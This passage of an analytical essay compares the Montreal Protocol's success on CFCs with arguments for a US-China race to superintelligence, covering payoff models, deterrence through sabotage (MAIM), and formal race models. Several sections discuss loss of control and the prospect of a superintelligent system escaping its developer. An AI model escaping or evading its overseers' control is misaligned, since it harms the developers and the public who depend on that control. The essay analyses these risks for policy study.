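Other countries' CFCs therefore did harm, possibly a great deal, but they never gave a country a security reason to produce its own. CFCs from Soviet refrigerators thinned the ozone over Kansas, and CFCs from extra American refrigerators would only have thinned it further. No country could use its CFCs to deter, block or outmatch another's, but it may be able to do so with missiles. Suppose a country's missiles reduce the harm from the other side's by an amount *h*, perhaps by deterring an attack. The loss from arming while the other side is armed is then *b* + *d* − *h*, and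 restraint is better only if *b* is greater than *c* + *h*. For CFCs *h* was zero, but for weapons, and in many arguments about AI, it is the main reason to build.

Armed forces did use some of the gases. Halons put out fires, and the EPA devoted one part of its study to their military uses. A tank crew needs a fire extinguisher whether or not the enemy's tanks have them, and giving up halons would not weaken an enemy enough to affect anyone's plans. Military usefulness raised *c*, the cost of doing without the gases, but it did not create a race, because the value of a gas to one side did not depend on how much of it the other side had.

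### Free riders, moving factories and poorer countries

The United States had reason to want a treaty even if it would gain from giving up CFCs alone. After the warnings of the 1970s, American shoppers more than halved their demand for aerosol sprays, and a federal ban on most CFC sprays in 1978 cut production by nearly 95 per cent. Europe then became the largest source of emissions. By Sunstein's figures, the participation of other countries would almost triple the benefit to Americans, and without it the ozone layer would be in nearly the same state in 2100 as if nobody had acted.

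Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, since important countries gained by cutting CFCs whatever others did. That holds for the United States and less clearly for smaller producers. He also gives rough worldwide figures that go back to a Canadian study of 1997 and run to 2060: benefits of about $1,131 billion and costs of $235 billion. Suppose a country accounts for a share *s* of the world's CFCs and would bear the same share of the costs and enjoy the same share of the benefits. If it acts alone, it pays 235*s*. It prevents a share *s* of the worldwide harm, worth 1,131*s*, but only a share *s* of that benefit stays at home, so it gains 1,131*s*². It comes out ahead if

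1,131*s*² > 235*s*, that is, if *s* > 235 ÷ 1,131 ≈ 0.21.

By these figures, acting alone was worthwhile only for a country with at least about a fifth of the world's CFCs. The United States had nearly half in the mid-1970s, while Britain had far less than a fifth. The threshold is probably too high, because the Canadian figures stop in 2060, before the worst of the expected ozone loss, and include only 333,500 avoided skin cancer deaths worldwide, whereas the EPA's include millions in the United States alone. Still, a government that believed figures like Canada's had a reason to let others act, which is the temptation Jehn describes.

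The Protocol dealt with free riding partly through its rules on when it took effect. According to the EPA, members had no obligations until eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified, so a government that ratified early did not risk cutting back alone.

Factories could also move to countries outside the agreement. DuPont, the American company that made more CFCs than any other, warned that other manufacturers would do this unless as many countries as possible joined. It argued in a position statement that only cooperative action among countries would be effective. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, explains how the Protocol dealt with this problem. Members had to limit their consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, as well as their production. If a member closed a factory that made 100 tonnes a year and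 a firm opened an identical one outside the treaty, a limit on production alone would let the member import the 100 tonnes and still comply, whereas the limit on consumption counts those imports.

Members also agreed to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, which the OECD described as a novel use of trade restrictions in environmental law. In Barrett's account, the threat was so credible that members never had to carry it out. They had good reason to do so if necessary, because the restrictions would protect their own companies from competitors that had not paid for the change. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives a similar example. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on steel in breach of world trade rules. With an American election less than a year away, the European Union prepared tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President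 George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

India and China complained that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced over 90 per cent of its CFCs, while their own people were only beginning to buy refrigerators. The skin cancer that dominated the American estimates mainly threatens people with light skin, so many poorer countries also had less to gain from limits. As Sunstein describes the compromise, developing countries could raise their CFC consumption up to a set level for ten years and then had ten more to halve it.

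In 1990 members added the Multilateral Fund to pay poorer countries the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the extra cost of doing without the gases. To use invented numbers, a country whose own restraint costs it 5 (*c*) and benefits it 2 (*b*) will go on using CFCs without the fund, because restraint would leave it 3 worse off. If the fund pays the 5, restraint leaves it 2 better off. China and India joined after richer members had agreed to the fund. Its first budget was a few hundred million dollars, and Barrett reports that rich countries had contributed over $2.5 billion by 2009. In the game above, other countries' restraint was worth about $2,200 billion to the United States alone, so even a much larger fund would have been a bargain for Americans.

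Researchers disagree about how much of the fall in CFCs the Protocol caused. Many countries cut their emissions earlier and further than it required, and some economists infer that such treaties only write down what each government would have done anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing the emissions allowed under the Protocol with those implied by countries' behaviour in the years when each managed CFCs alone. The comparison requires a guess about what would have happened without a treaty, and countries that cut early may have done so because they expected one.

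### When somebody broke the rules

Manufacturers used the gas CFC-11 to make plastic foam. In the 2010s, factories in China produced it illegally, which tested how the treaty's members respond when one country's firms cheat.

Scientists detected the factories because measurements of ordinary air showed that CFC-11 was disappearing more slowly than expected. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of eastern China, had recorded bursts of the gas. By tracing the winds backward, researchers in 2019 located a large part of the increase in emissions in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China soon stopped most of the production.

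No government is known to have resumed CFC production in reply to China's, even though the United States and China had poor relations and had begun a tariff war in 2018. New American CFCs would not have protected anyone from the Chinese ones, and other members only needed the Chinese factories to close. The United States responded very differently to Russian missiles at almost the same time. It accused Russia of building a type of missile that a 1987 treaty banned, withdrew from the treaty in August 2019, and within three weeks tested its own missile with a range the treaty had forbidden.

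The episode is good evidence that cheating over CFCs does not start a race, but it does not show why. By 2018 other countries had closed their factories and their companies were selling replacements, so they had little to gain, even commercially, from returning to CFCs. Cheating was also unusually easy to detect, because scientists in any country could tell from the gas itself that someone had released it.

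### The rivalry between American and European companies

Governments distrusted each other's motives over ozone. European officials suspected that the Reagan administration wanted strict limits because American companies had secretly developed substitutes. Sunstein thinks American producers probably saw a commercial advantage in new products, but that public relations also mattered and the producers' reasons remain unclear.

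The suspicion was understandable. In the 1970s a DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the link between chlorine and ozone was "purely speculative", and the industry campaigned against regulation for years. The aerosol ban then gave American companies a reason to look for replacements and left them with less to lose from a treaty. In 1986, after progress on substitutes, DuPont supported an international freeze. In *There's money in the air*, their article on the company's strategy, Maxwell and Briscoe argue that regulation offered DuPont and a few others new and more profitable markets just as CFCs were becoming less profitable. They also give weight to the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation.

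The British had their own commercial reasons to resist strict limits. CFC exports earned Britain a good deal of foreign exchange, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers. Officials in Europe accused the Americans of scaremongering. Each side also tended to propose limits that would cost it little. When the United States began to press for international controls in 1983, for example, it proposed that everyone ban CFCs in aerosols, which it had already done. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes DuPont and ICI as important influences on their governments' negotiating positions. In 1987 the Americans wanted a cut of 95 per cent and the Europeans wanted a freeze, and they settled on a cut of 50 per cent.

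This commercial rivalry ended up helping the treaty. A European company that feared an American lead in substitutes could develop its own, and more substitutes meant less use of CFCs. By 1990 ICI had realised how much it might earn from replacements, and the European Community was pushing for a complete phase-out by 2000. The replacements caused harm too, since HCFCs do some damage to ozone and HFCs warm the climate. But unlike states that acquire more weapons because they fear each other's, the companies were competing to replace the dangerous technology.

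### Why climate change has gone differently

Carbon dioxide also spreads around the world and harms the country that releases it, whether or not other countries release it too. By both the vanished-rival test and the sole-holder test, the danger lies in the technology, yet governments have done much less to limit emissions. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required industrial countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 per cent on average. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such agreement, and the United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above its target.

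Orszag and Dinan (2008), two economists who commented on Sunstein's article, note that Britain was reluctant to act on ozone but keen on climate limits, while the United States was the reverse. Sunstein attributes this to each country's estimate of its domestic costs and benefits. The source of the danger cannot explain the difference, because both dangers came from the technology itself.

The ozone and Kyoto limits differ most clearly in their costs. Prominent analyses at the time found that the Kyoto limits would cost the United States far more than they would bring it, even if every other member complied. In the notation of the ozone game, *c* was greater than *b*, so each country would rather have left the cutting to others. Barrett adds that ozone loss harms every country, while gradual warming benefits some, at least for a time. Still, in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, Barrett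 (1998) calculated that the total benefits of the Kyoto cuts should exceed the total costs if countries made them as cheaply as possible. The cuts were therefore a prisoner's dilemma, because countries could gain from them collectively even though each had reason not to make them.

Substitutes and the number of producers also made carbon dioxide harder to limit than CFCs. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (1988) counted five American producers of CFCs and halons and several foreign ones. These companies were best placed to invent and sell replacements, and the treaty created a market for the new products as it closed the old one. Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, cars, steelworks, cement kilns and cleared forests. Magraw (2008), the president of the Center for International Environmental Law, criticised Sunstein for underestimating how much broader these activities are and how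 much deeper the necessary measures must go. Trade restrictions also work less well for carbon dioxide. A customs officer can identify a drum of CFC-12, but as Barrett observes, two identical products from the same country may have caused very different emissions, depending on how the electricity used to make them was generated.

HFCs and methyl bromide help to show which of these factors matter. In both cases the danger lay in the technology, and the outcome followed the price and quality of the alternatives. HFCs are greenhouse gases that do not harm ozone. Barrett argued in 2009 that governments could phase them out with an agreement modelled on Montreal, because they come from a limited set of industries. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to phase them down under the Montreal Protocol itself. Methyl bromide, a poisonous fumigant, does deplete ozone, and members already had a successful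 treaty for it. Even so, the effort to phase it out almost stalled in a dispute that began in 2003, according to E-International Relations, a website on world politics. American growers of strawberries and tomatoes insisted that they had no adequate replacement.

Cheap substitutes and a small number of producers explain much of why governments limited CFCs so quickly and thoroughly. The fact that all countries shared the danger explains less of that success, but it does explain why a failure to agree on limits did not turn into a race. Governments that miss their climate targets usually do so because coal, oil and gas are cheap and voters dislike paying more. Their industries also complain about foreign competitors with lower costs, which can delay cuts but does not lead a defence ministry to demand more carbon dioxide because China emits so much. A danger shared by all removes the security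 reason to accelerate, but governments must still find limits worth the expense. CFCs gave governments no security reason to accelerate and were cheap to replace, so the ozone case alone cannot show whether governments would have given up a gas that was just as harmful to themselves but that an enemy could have used to defeat them.

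## The argument for racing when the danger is a rival's lead

A country could not protect itself from other countries' CFCs by making more of its own. People who want the United States to win an AI race think AI is different, because better systems at home are the best protection against a rival's. They recommend competitive acceleration, in which a state speeds up its own development, and often tries to slow the rival's, in order to stay ahead. With China as the usual rival, the argument runs as follows:

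1. The state that first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain a large and lasting advantage over the others.
2. The rival will try to build it whatever one's own state does.
3. Restraint at home would not slow the rival down.
4. A rival's lead would be worse than the hazards of haste.
5. Therefore one's own state should accelerate, and deny the rival what it needs to keep up.

Leopold Aschenbrenner defends nearly all of this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He had worked on an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. According to a course page at Aalborg University, he then founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion.

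Two commissions created by Congress have given official versions of this argument. The first was the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The second was the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve commissioners approved. Their first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as good as people at every kind of intellectual task. The commissioners wanted long-term government contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies the project would need.

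The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent. Racing could still be justified at those odds, since people sensibly insure against much less likely disasters. But insurance can cost too much, and racing has dangers of its own.

### How large and lasting the advantage would be

The winner's advantage is how much a state gains over its rival by getting a technology first. Aschenbrenner thinks this advantage would be overwhelming for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition had weapons twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq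 had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the ground war lasted a hundred hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

The comparison depends on the length of the lead. At a century of progress per decade, a state two years ahead would have weapons about twenty years better, roughly the Gulf War gap. A state two months ahead would have weapons less than two years better, and armies often cope with gaps of that size. Aschenbrenner answers that there may be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which do the same. A few months could then separate systems about as able as people from systems far beyond them. He thinks superhuman hacking alone might shut down an enemy's armed forces.

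He also expects the advantage to hold against nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. Members of the China commission have claimed less in public. One member, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power (Martina and Tong 2024). His claim does not imply that the loser would be permanently helpless.

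The distinction matters because a race needs a point at which someone wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that countries do not race for GDP. If coming second in AI only makes a country somewhat poorer and weaker, it can catch up later and has much less reason to take large risks to be first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who set out the argument for racing in order to reject it, doubt that any single step in AI capability would let one state dominate another. On an imaginary scale of capability, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would therefore have to get far ahead, which they argue is hard. Extra chips and data may bring diminishing gains at the frontier, while a follower can copy the leader. The follower can train a new model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation,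 or steal a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run the model itself. Specialists generally rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where the highest level would keep out the best-funded state spies.

The political scientist James Fearon raised a more military objection in a 2025 essay for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he argues that countermeasures could defeat the schemes for disarming a nuclear power, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. He and other sceptics add that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production before anyone can use them.

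Defenders of racing can answer each of these points, though not with certainty. An intelligence explosion might let the leader pull away faster than anyone could copy it, but only if the gains from better algorithms do not shrink with each round, and nobody knows whether that would hold. A system much cleverer than people might also find a way round countermeasures that seem sound to us. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, concede this, comparing speculation on the subject to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

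Aschenbrenner agrees with the critics about espionage. He wrote that infiltrating American laboratories was trivially easy for China and that the government should lock them down. Until the laboratories are secure, Chinese spies can steal American advances, so accelerating first may speed up China's progress too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude only that a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates of racing suppose. That seems right, and it makes the first premise a serious possibility, but not one a government can take for granted.

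### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China's models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories. He did not claim that China was already racing, but he expected "extraordinary efforts" once the Communist Party recognised the importance of AGI. Most of his case is about what China could do then. Its factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that an Nvidia chip gave two to three times the performance per dollar of an equivalent Huawei one. He also thought China could steal the algorithms. He expected power to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and in the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

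Helberg went further, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, called the commission's evidence for a race "threadbare". The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commissioners describing the two countries as "neck and neck", but they were talking about emerging technologies in general, with the leader varying from one to the next.

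Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, makes the strongest denial that China is racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. In *The most dangerous fiction* (2026), he concludes that this belief is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him with approval. Writing in October 2026, they do not yet see the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they judge that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had similarly observed in 2025 that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download them.

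The last observation is the strongest evidence, because a government that planned to dominate others with its AI would be unlikely to let its companies give the models away. But the companies could quickly stop doing so, and their openness may only show that the models are not yet valuable enough to hide.

There is also evidence on the other side. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, presented a roadmap to superintelligence, and the next month NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about the subject. Wu's roadmap shows that a large Chinese company wants superintelligence, or wants customers and investors to think so, and American companies have said similar things for years. The roadmap does not show that the Chinese government has adopted the goal, but a state that supports its technology firms so heavily could adopt a company's goal faster than most.

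Michael Kuiken, a member of the China commission, thinks it would be a mistake to wait for proof. In an interview for Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), published soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had startled Washington, he argued that Americans should assume China's progress could surprise them at any time and should not rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. This assumption is a sensible reason to watch closely but a weak reason to race, because a lack of evidence fits it as well as evidence would, so nothing could count against it. Aschenbrenner's figures also suggest that a Chinese project on the largest scale would be hard to hide. He expected the biggest training cluster to need 100 gigawatts, the output of about a hundred large nuclear reactors, though a stolen algorithm would be much easier to conceal.

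Forecasts about what a government will want are also less reliable than forecasts about chips and power. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of Aschenbrenner's predictions, finds his accounts of computing and energy more convincing than his accounts of political coalitions. His expectation that the Communist Party will wake up is a political forecast. The evidence so far supports a weaker claim than the second premise: China wants to be strong in AI, and it might race to superintelligence if its leaders came to believe that the loser would be at the winner's mercy.

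### Whether American restraint would slow China

China's leaders could want superintelligence very much and still pursue it at a speed that depends on the United States, partly out of fear. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, observes that when American companies tell Washington that the loser of an AI race will be permanently subjugated, Beijing hears it too. If Chinese leaders believe it, they will probably try either to catch up or to stop everyone. She describes a feedback loop, known as the security dilemma, in which each side's efforts justify the other's. In May 2024, after the United States had restricted chip sales, China announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own semiconductor industry.

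Imitation is another link between American and Chinese progress. Aschenbrenner remarked that one Chinese model, Yi-34B, had essentially the same design as Meta's Llama 2, with a few lines of code changed. If Chinese laboratories advance partly by copying American ones, slower American progress would leave them less to copy. His account of how China could compete therefore counts against the third premise, even though he offers it in support of racing.

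He would probably reply that the technology itself will alert Beijing. Once AI starts to do the work of software engineers and companies reach valuations of $10 trillion, he wrote, the Communist Party will notice no matter what anyone in Washington says. If so, softer language from American officials would change little unless American companies also slowed down. Nobody has tried that, so estimates of how China would react are guesses.

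Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoffs that show how much depends on the guess. They start with the figures an advocate of racing might give, then revise them to reflect their own objections. The table shows what one state gets, and higher numbers are better.

| Outcome for one's own state | As advocates of racing see it | After the objections |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
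| It holds back and the rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma. In the right-hand column, racing alone is worth no more than joint restraint because the advantage may not last, and a race between both states is worth less because it is more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. They are correct that it is not strictly dominant, since a state whose rival holds back gets 3 either way. But if the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing therefore never does worse, and it does better whenever there is any chance that the rival will race.

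That reasoning treats the rival's choice as fixed. Suppose instead that the rival can see what one's own state does and responds to it. Let *p* be the chance that it holds back if one's own state races, and *q* the chance that it holds back if one's own state does too. Then the average payoffs are:

Racing: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

Holding back: 3*q*

Holding back is better if *q* is greater than (1 + 2*p*)/3. If the rival is certain to race against a racer, *p* is 0, and restraint is the better choice as soon as there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will match it. If the rival pays no attention, *p* and *q* are equal and restraint is never better. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs, so the one-in-three threshold is an illustration.)

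They recognise that much depends on the rival's response. They decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its opponent would race regardless, and argue that no such certainty exists. A state that races gives its opponent a reason to fear domination, and may also convince it, wrongly, that joint restraint was never possible. The advocate's first premise makes provoking a race more dangerous, because the larger the winner's advantage, the worse off the state that provoked the race would be if its rival won.

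### Whether a rival's lead would be worse than haste

The 2021 commissioners treated delay as the main danger. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* quotes their warning that putting off the adoption of AI would leave the next generation of Americans using the previous century's tools against a modern adversary.

Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence might never lose power. Past dictatorships ended because soldiers mutinied, officers staged coups or crowds took to the streets. A ruler with superintelligence could have an army and police force of obedient machines and could examine every citizen for signs of dissent. Aschenbrenner points to the Chinese government's detention of a million Uyghurs and its suppression of freedom in Hong Kong, but he admits that he does not know the government's intentions and that it might behave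 responsibly abroad.

When Axios asked Kuiken how the commission had weighed the danger that humans might lose control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the US government have the capability than the Chinese government. He acknowledged that there were risks along the way. But his main answer addressed the danger from a rival, and Axios had asked about a danger that would exist even without one. Someone who prefers American democracy to Chinese government still needs to know whether American officials could control the system.

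Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. The best known is loss of control, which engineers might prevent by solving the alignment problem, that is, by getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Even then, a small group could seize an obedient system and use it to rule, a frightened rival could start a war to prevent defeat, and competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions to machines until they no longer governed themselves. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States. The fear of permanent tyranny is therefore partly a fear of the technology, since the danger would remain if only one's own country had it.

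Racing also leaves less time to make systems safe. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models and use it as a research assistant before a more capable one replaces it. Advocates of racing reply that safety research needs advanced models to work on, so a slower pace would slow the research too. This is probably true of some technical work, but it is much less true of laws, inspections and agreements between governments, which take time however good the models are.

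Aschenbrenner's better reply is that a lead is a safety measure. He expects that during an intelligence explosion the leading country may need to pause for perhaps six months to make sure it can trust its systems. A country two years ahead could pause and still be eighteen months ahead, but a country two months ahead would lose its lead and might not dare to stop. He therefore regards a close race as the worst case for safety and wants the United States to build a large lead.

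This argument works only if racing lengthens the lead and the leader is willing to use that lead to slow down. If China speeds up in response, both countries reach dangerous systems sooner with about the same gap between them. A government that has spent years telling its citizens that second place means subjugation may also find it hard to stop when it is ahead. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall that some Americans during the Cold War thought it "better" to be "dead than Red", and worry that officials in an AI race might likewise accept a double-digit risk of losing control so as not to fall behind. Several formal models and Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) address whether racing can still serve a state's own interests once the risk of losing control is taken into account.

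### From a dangerous rival to a policy

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow, because a government that fears a rival's lead has options besides accelerating. It can hold the rival back, agree on limits with it, or threaten to wreck any project that comes too close to success. The United States did some of each during the Cold War, while also accelerating its own work.

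Acceleration and denial are easy to confuse because advocates usually want both. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report proposed both a Manhattan Project and a task force on limiting China's access to advanced technology. But a government can deny technology to a rival without accelerating its own development. If the aim is a margin for safety, slowing the rival by a year adds as much to that margin as getting ahead by a year, without cutting short safety work at home. Export controls on chips can only partly slow a rival, because they do not stop algorithms from spreading. They can also add to the rival's fears. Werner notes that China answered the American controls by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. She also warns that a cornered China might move against Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

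Aschenbrenner calls the idea of a treaty "fanciful". One reason is breakout, in which a state secretly starts a crash programme and wins before the others can react. He thinks arms control was stable in the 1980s because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. When both sides have very few weapons, or the technology is changing fast, a state that cheats can gain a decisive advantage. This is a serious objection to a bare promise not to build superintelligence, but a weaker one to a treaty with good inspection, since breakout takes time and a large data centre is visible. His other argument is that climate treaties have a poor record, even though he thinks they dealt with a much easier problem. But those treaties struggled mainly because cutting emissions was expensive, so they are weak evidence about whether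 rivals can restrain each other when both fear for their security.

Aschenbrenner would negotiate only once the United States was clearly going to win. Washington would then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting American safety rules. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack before then, and Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first. It is also unclear why Beijing would believe a promise of non-interference from a government that would soon be strong enough to break it without consequences.

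In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from much the same fear but recommend something else. Schmidt had chaired the commission that in 2021 told Americans to hurry. The three think that major powers may soon be in a situation resembling nuclear deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that sees a rival close to superintelligence has good reason to stop the project, because the rival might use the system to dominate it or nobody might be able to control the system. It could use covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. They argue that these measures are cheaper and more likely to succeed than trying to win the race, and that if each state knows the other can take them, neither will bid for a monopoly. They present MAIM as a description of existing incentives and deny that they are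 calling for attacks.

MAIM would deter racing as a treaty penalty would, but without a treaty. In the advocate's version of the game, a state gets 4 from racing alone and 3 from joint restraint. Suppose the rival would wreck a bid for superintelligence with probability *r*, and a wrecked bid is worth 0. The bid is then worth 4(1 − *r*) on average, which is less than 3 when *r* is above one in four. Even a state that cared only about its rival's lead, and not about loss of control, would then do better to hold back.

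Critics doubt that the threat would be credible or clear enough. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed state over something that looks as harmless as a computer programme, though they add that the United States did risk nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also sceptical in their 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. AI is also much harder to count than missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the main governments would all have to believe that going past a certain point would bring an attack, and that a government that didn't understand this could pass that point without meaning to.

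They also expect the gentler forms of sabotage to become less effective. A large state-backed project would have strong security and could set many AI systems to finding and fixing its own weaknesses. If cyberattacks stopped working, missiles would be the only option left, and a government that misjudged what was happening in a foreign data centre might fire them. Better security would therefore help Aschenbrenner's strategy, in which the United States makes its laboratories impenetrable to keep its lead, but weaken deterrence through sabotage, which depends on each side's projects remaining vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles.

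Deterrence would probably also be temporary. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so in time a state may be able to reach superintelligence without a data centre large enough to find and destroy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still do not reject MAIM, because a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war and they cannot say which would raise it more. They would rather use the time MAIM might provide for joint restriction, in which several states agree to limit the same technology or the same use of it. Such an agreement would need inspections to show whether each side was complying, and penalties heavy enough to make cheating not worth the risk.

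Rivals can also cooperate on safety without limiting the technology. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because a Soviet warhead in the wrong hands would have endangered Americans as well. Rendall and colleagues likewise propose sharing AI alignment methods, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

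## When the technology threatens its owner as well as the rival

A superintelligence under Chinese control might let China dominate the United States, and one under nobody's control might ruin both countries. If both outcomes are possible, a government has to weigh the danger from its rival against the danger from the technology itself. Since 2013 several researchers have modeled this choice mathematically. They agree on most of the mathematics but disagree about how often two rivals would hold back.

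### The first race model

Most later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), a paper written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and published in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. With probability *s*, the winner's AI works as intended and the winner gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster and everybody gets 0.

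A team that loses to a rival whose AI works gets a payoff of 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. When *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and when *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the loser as a disaster. Enmity is an early version of the winner's advantage.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or any other team is. With *n* teams and enmity *e*, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, safety is one half, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams the risk is 80 per cent. If two teams have an enmity of one half, they choose complete safety and the risk disappears. If *e* is 0, no team has a reason to cut corners, however many teams there are.

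If the two full enemies can see each other's capabilities, the risk rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader who sees a competitor close behind drops precautions to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising. It complicates the usual advice that rivals should be open with each other, since openness about capabilities can intensify a race even when openness about precautions would calm it.

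Their model cannot represent someone who thinks extinction is much worse than defeat. A disaster has a payoff of 0, and at full enmity losing does too, so a team about to lose risks nothing by gambling. The later models are meant to settle whether rivals would gamble when a disaster is far worse than losing.

### Two states that would both rather stop

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant advocates of racing their assumptions that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know this, and care above all about survival. They argue that, if these assumptions are true, a race would be extremely dangerous for the states taking part.

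One danger is war, because a nuclear power about to lose its deterrent would have good reason to attack first. Katzke and Futerman see three ways a racing state might avoid such an attack. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. It might hide the project, which they think unlikely given the electricity, chips and people involved. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, but then the race is so close that the leader has no time for safety. A lead long enough for the safety pause Aschenbrenner wants is therefore also the one most likely to provoke an attack.

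The second danger is loss of control. A system strong enough to defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of its own developer if it escaped. Katzke and Futerman argue that escape is more likely in a world where racing makes sense, because a decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast, which leaves little time to work out how to control each new system. They take no position on how likely escape is in general. Even a system that stayed under control would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country.

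From these dangers they conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then better on average if the chance that the other state holds back is above one in nine. They therefore think inspections could be far from perfect and still support a treaty.

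The one-in-nine figure depends on payoffs they chose to illustrate the game's structure, and another of their examples gives a different result. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if it does not. Suppose it also regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad. Building carries a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome and restraint a 20 per cent chance, so it builds. It would hold back if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent.

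Katzke and Futerman's conclusion also depends heavily on what they assume governments want. A state that wants only to survive gains nothing by beating a rival that is not racing, so even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe makes it hold back when its rival does. A state that wants supremacy for its own sake, or for the wealth it would bring, would race even against a rival that had stopped if the risk seemed small compared with the gain.

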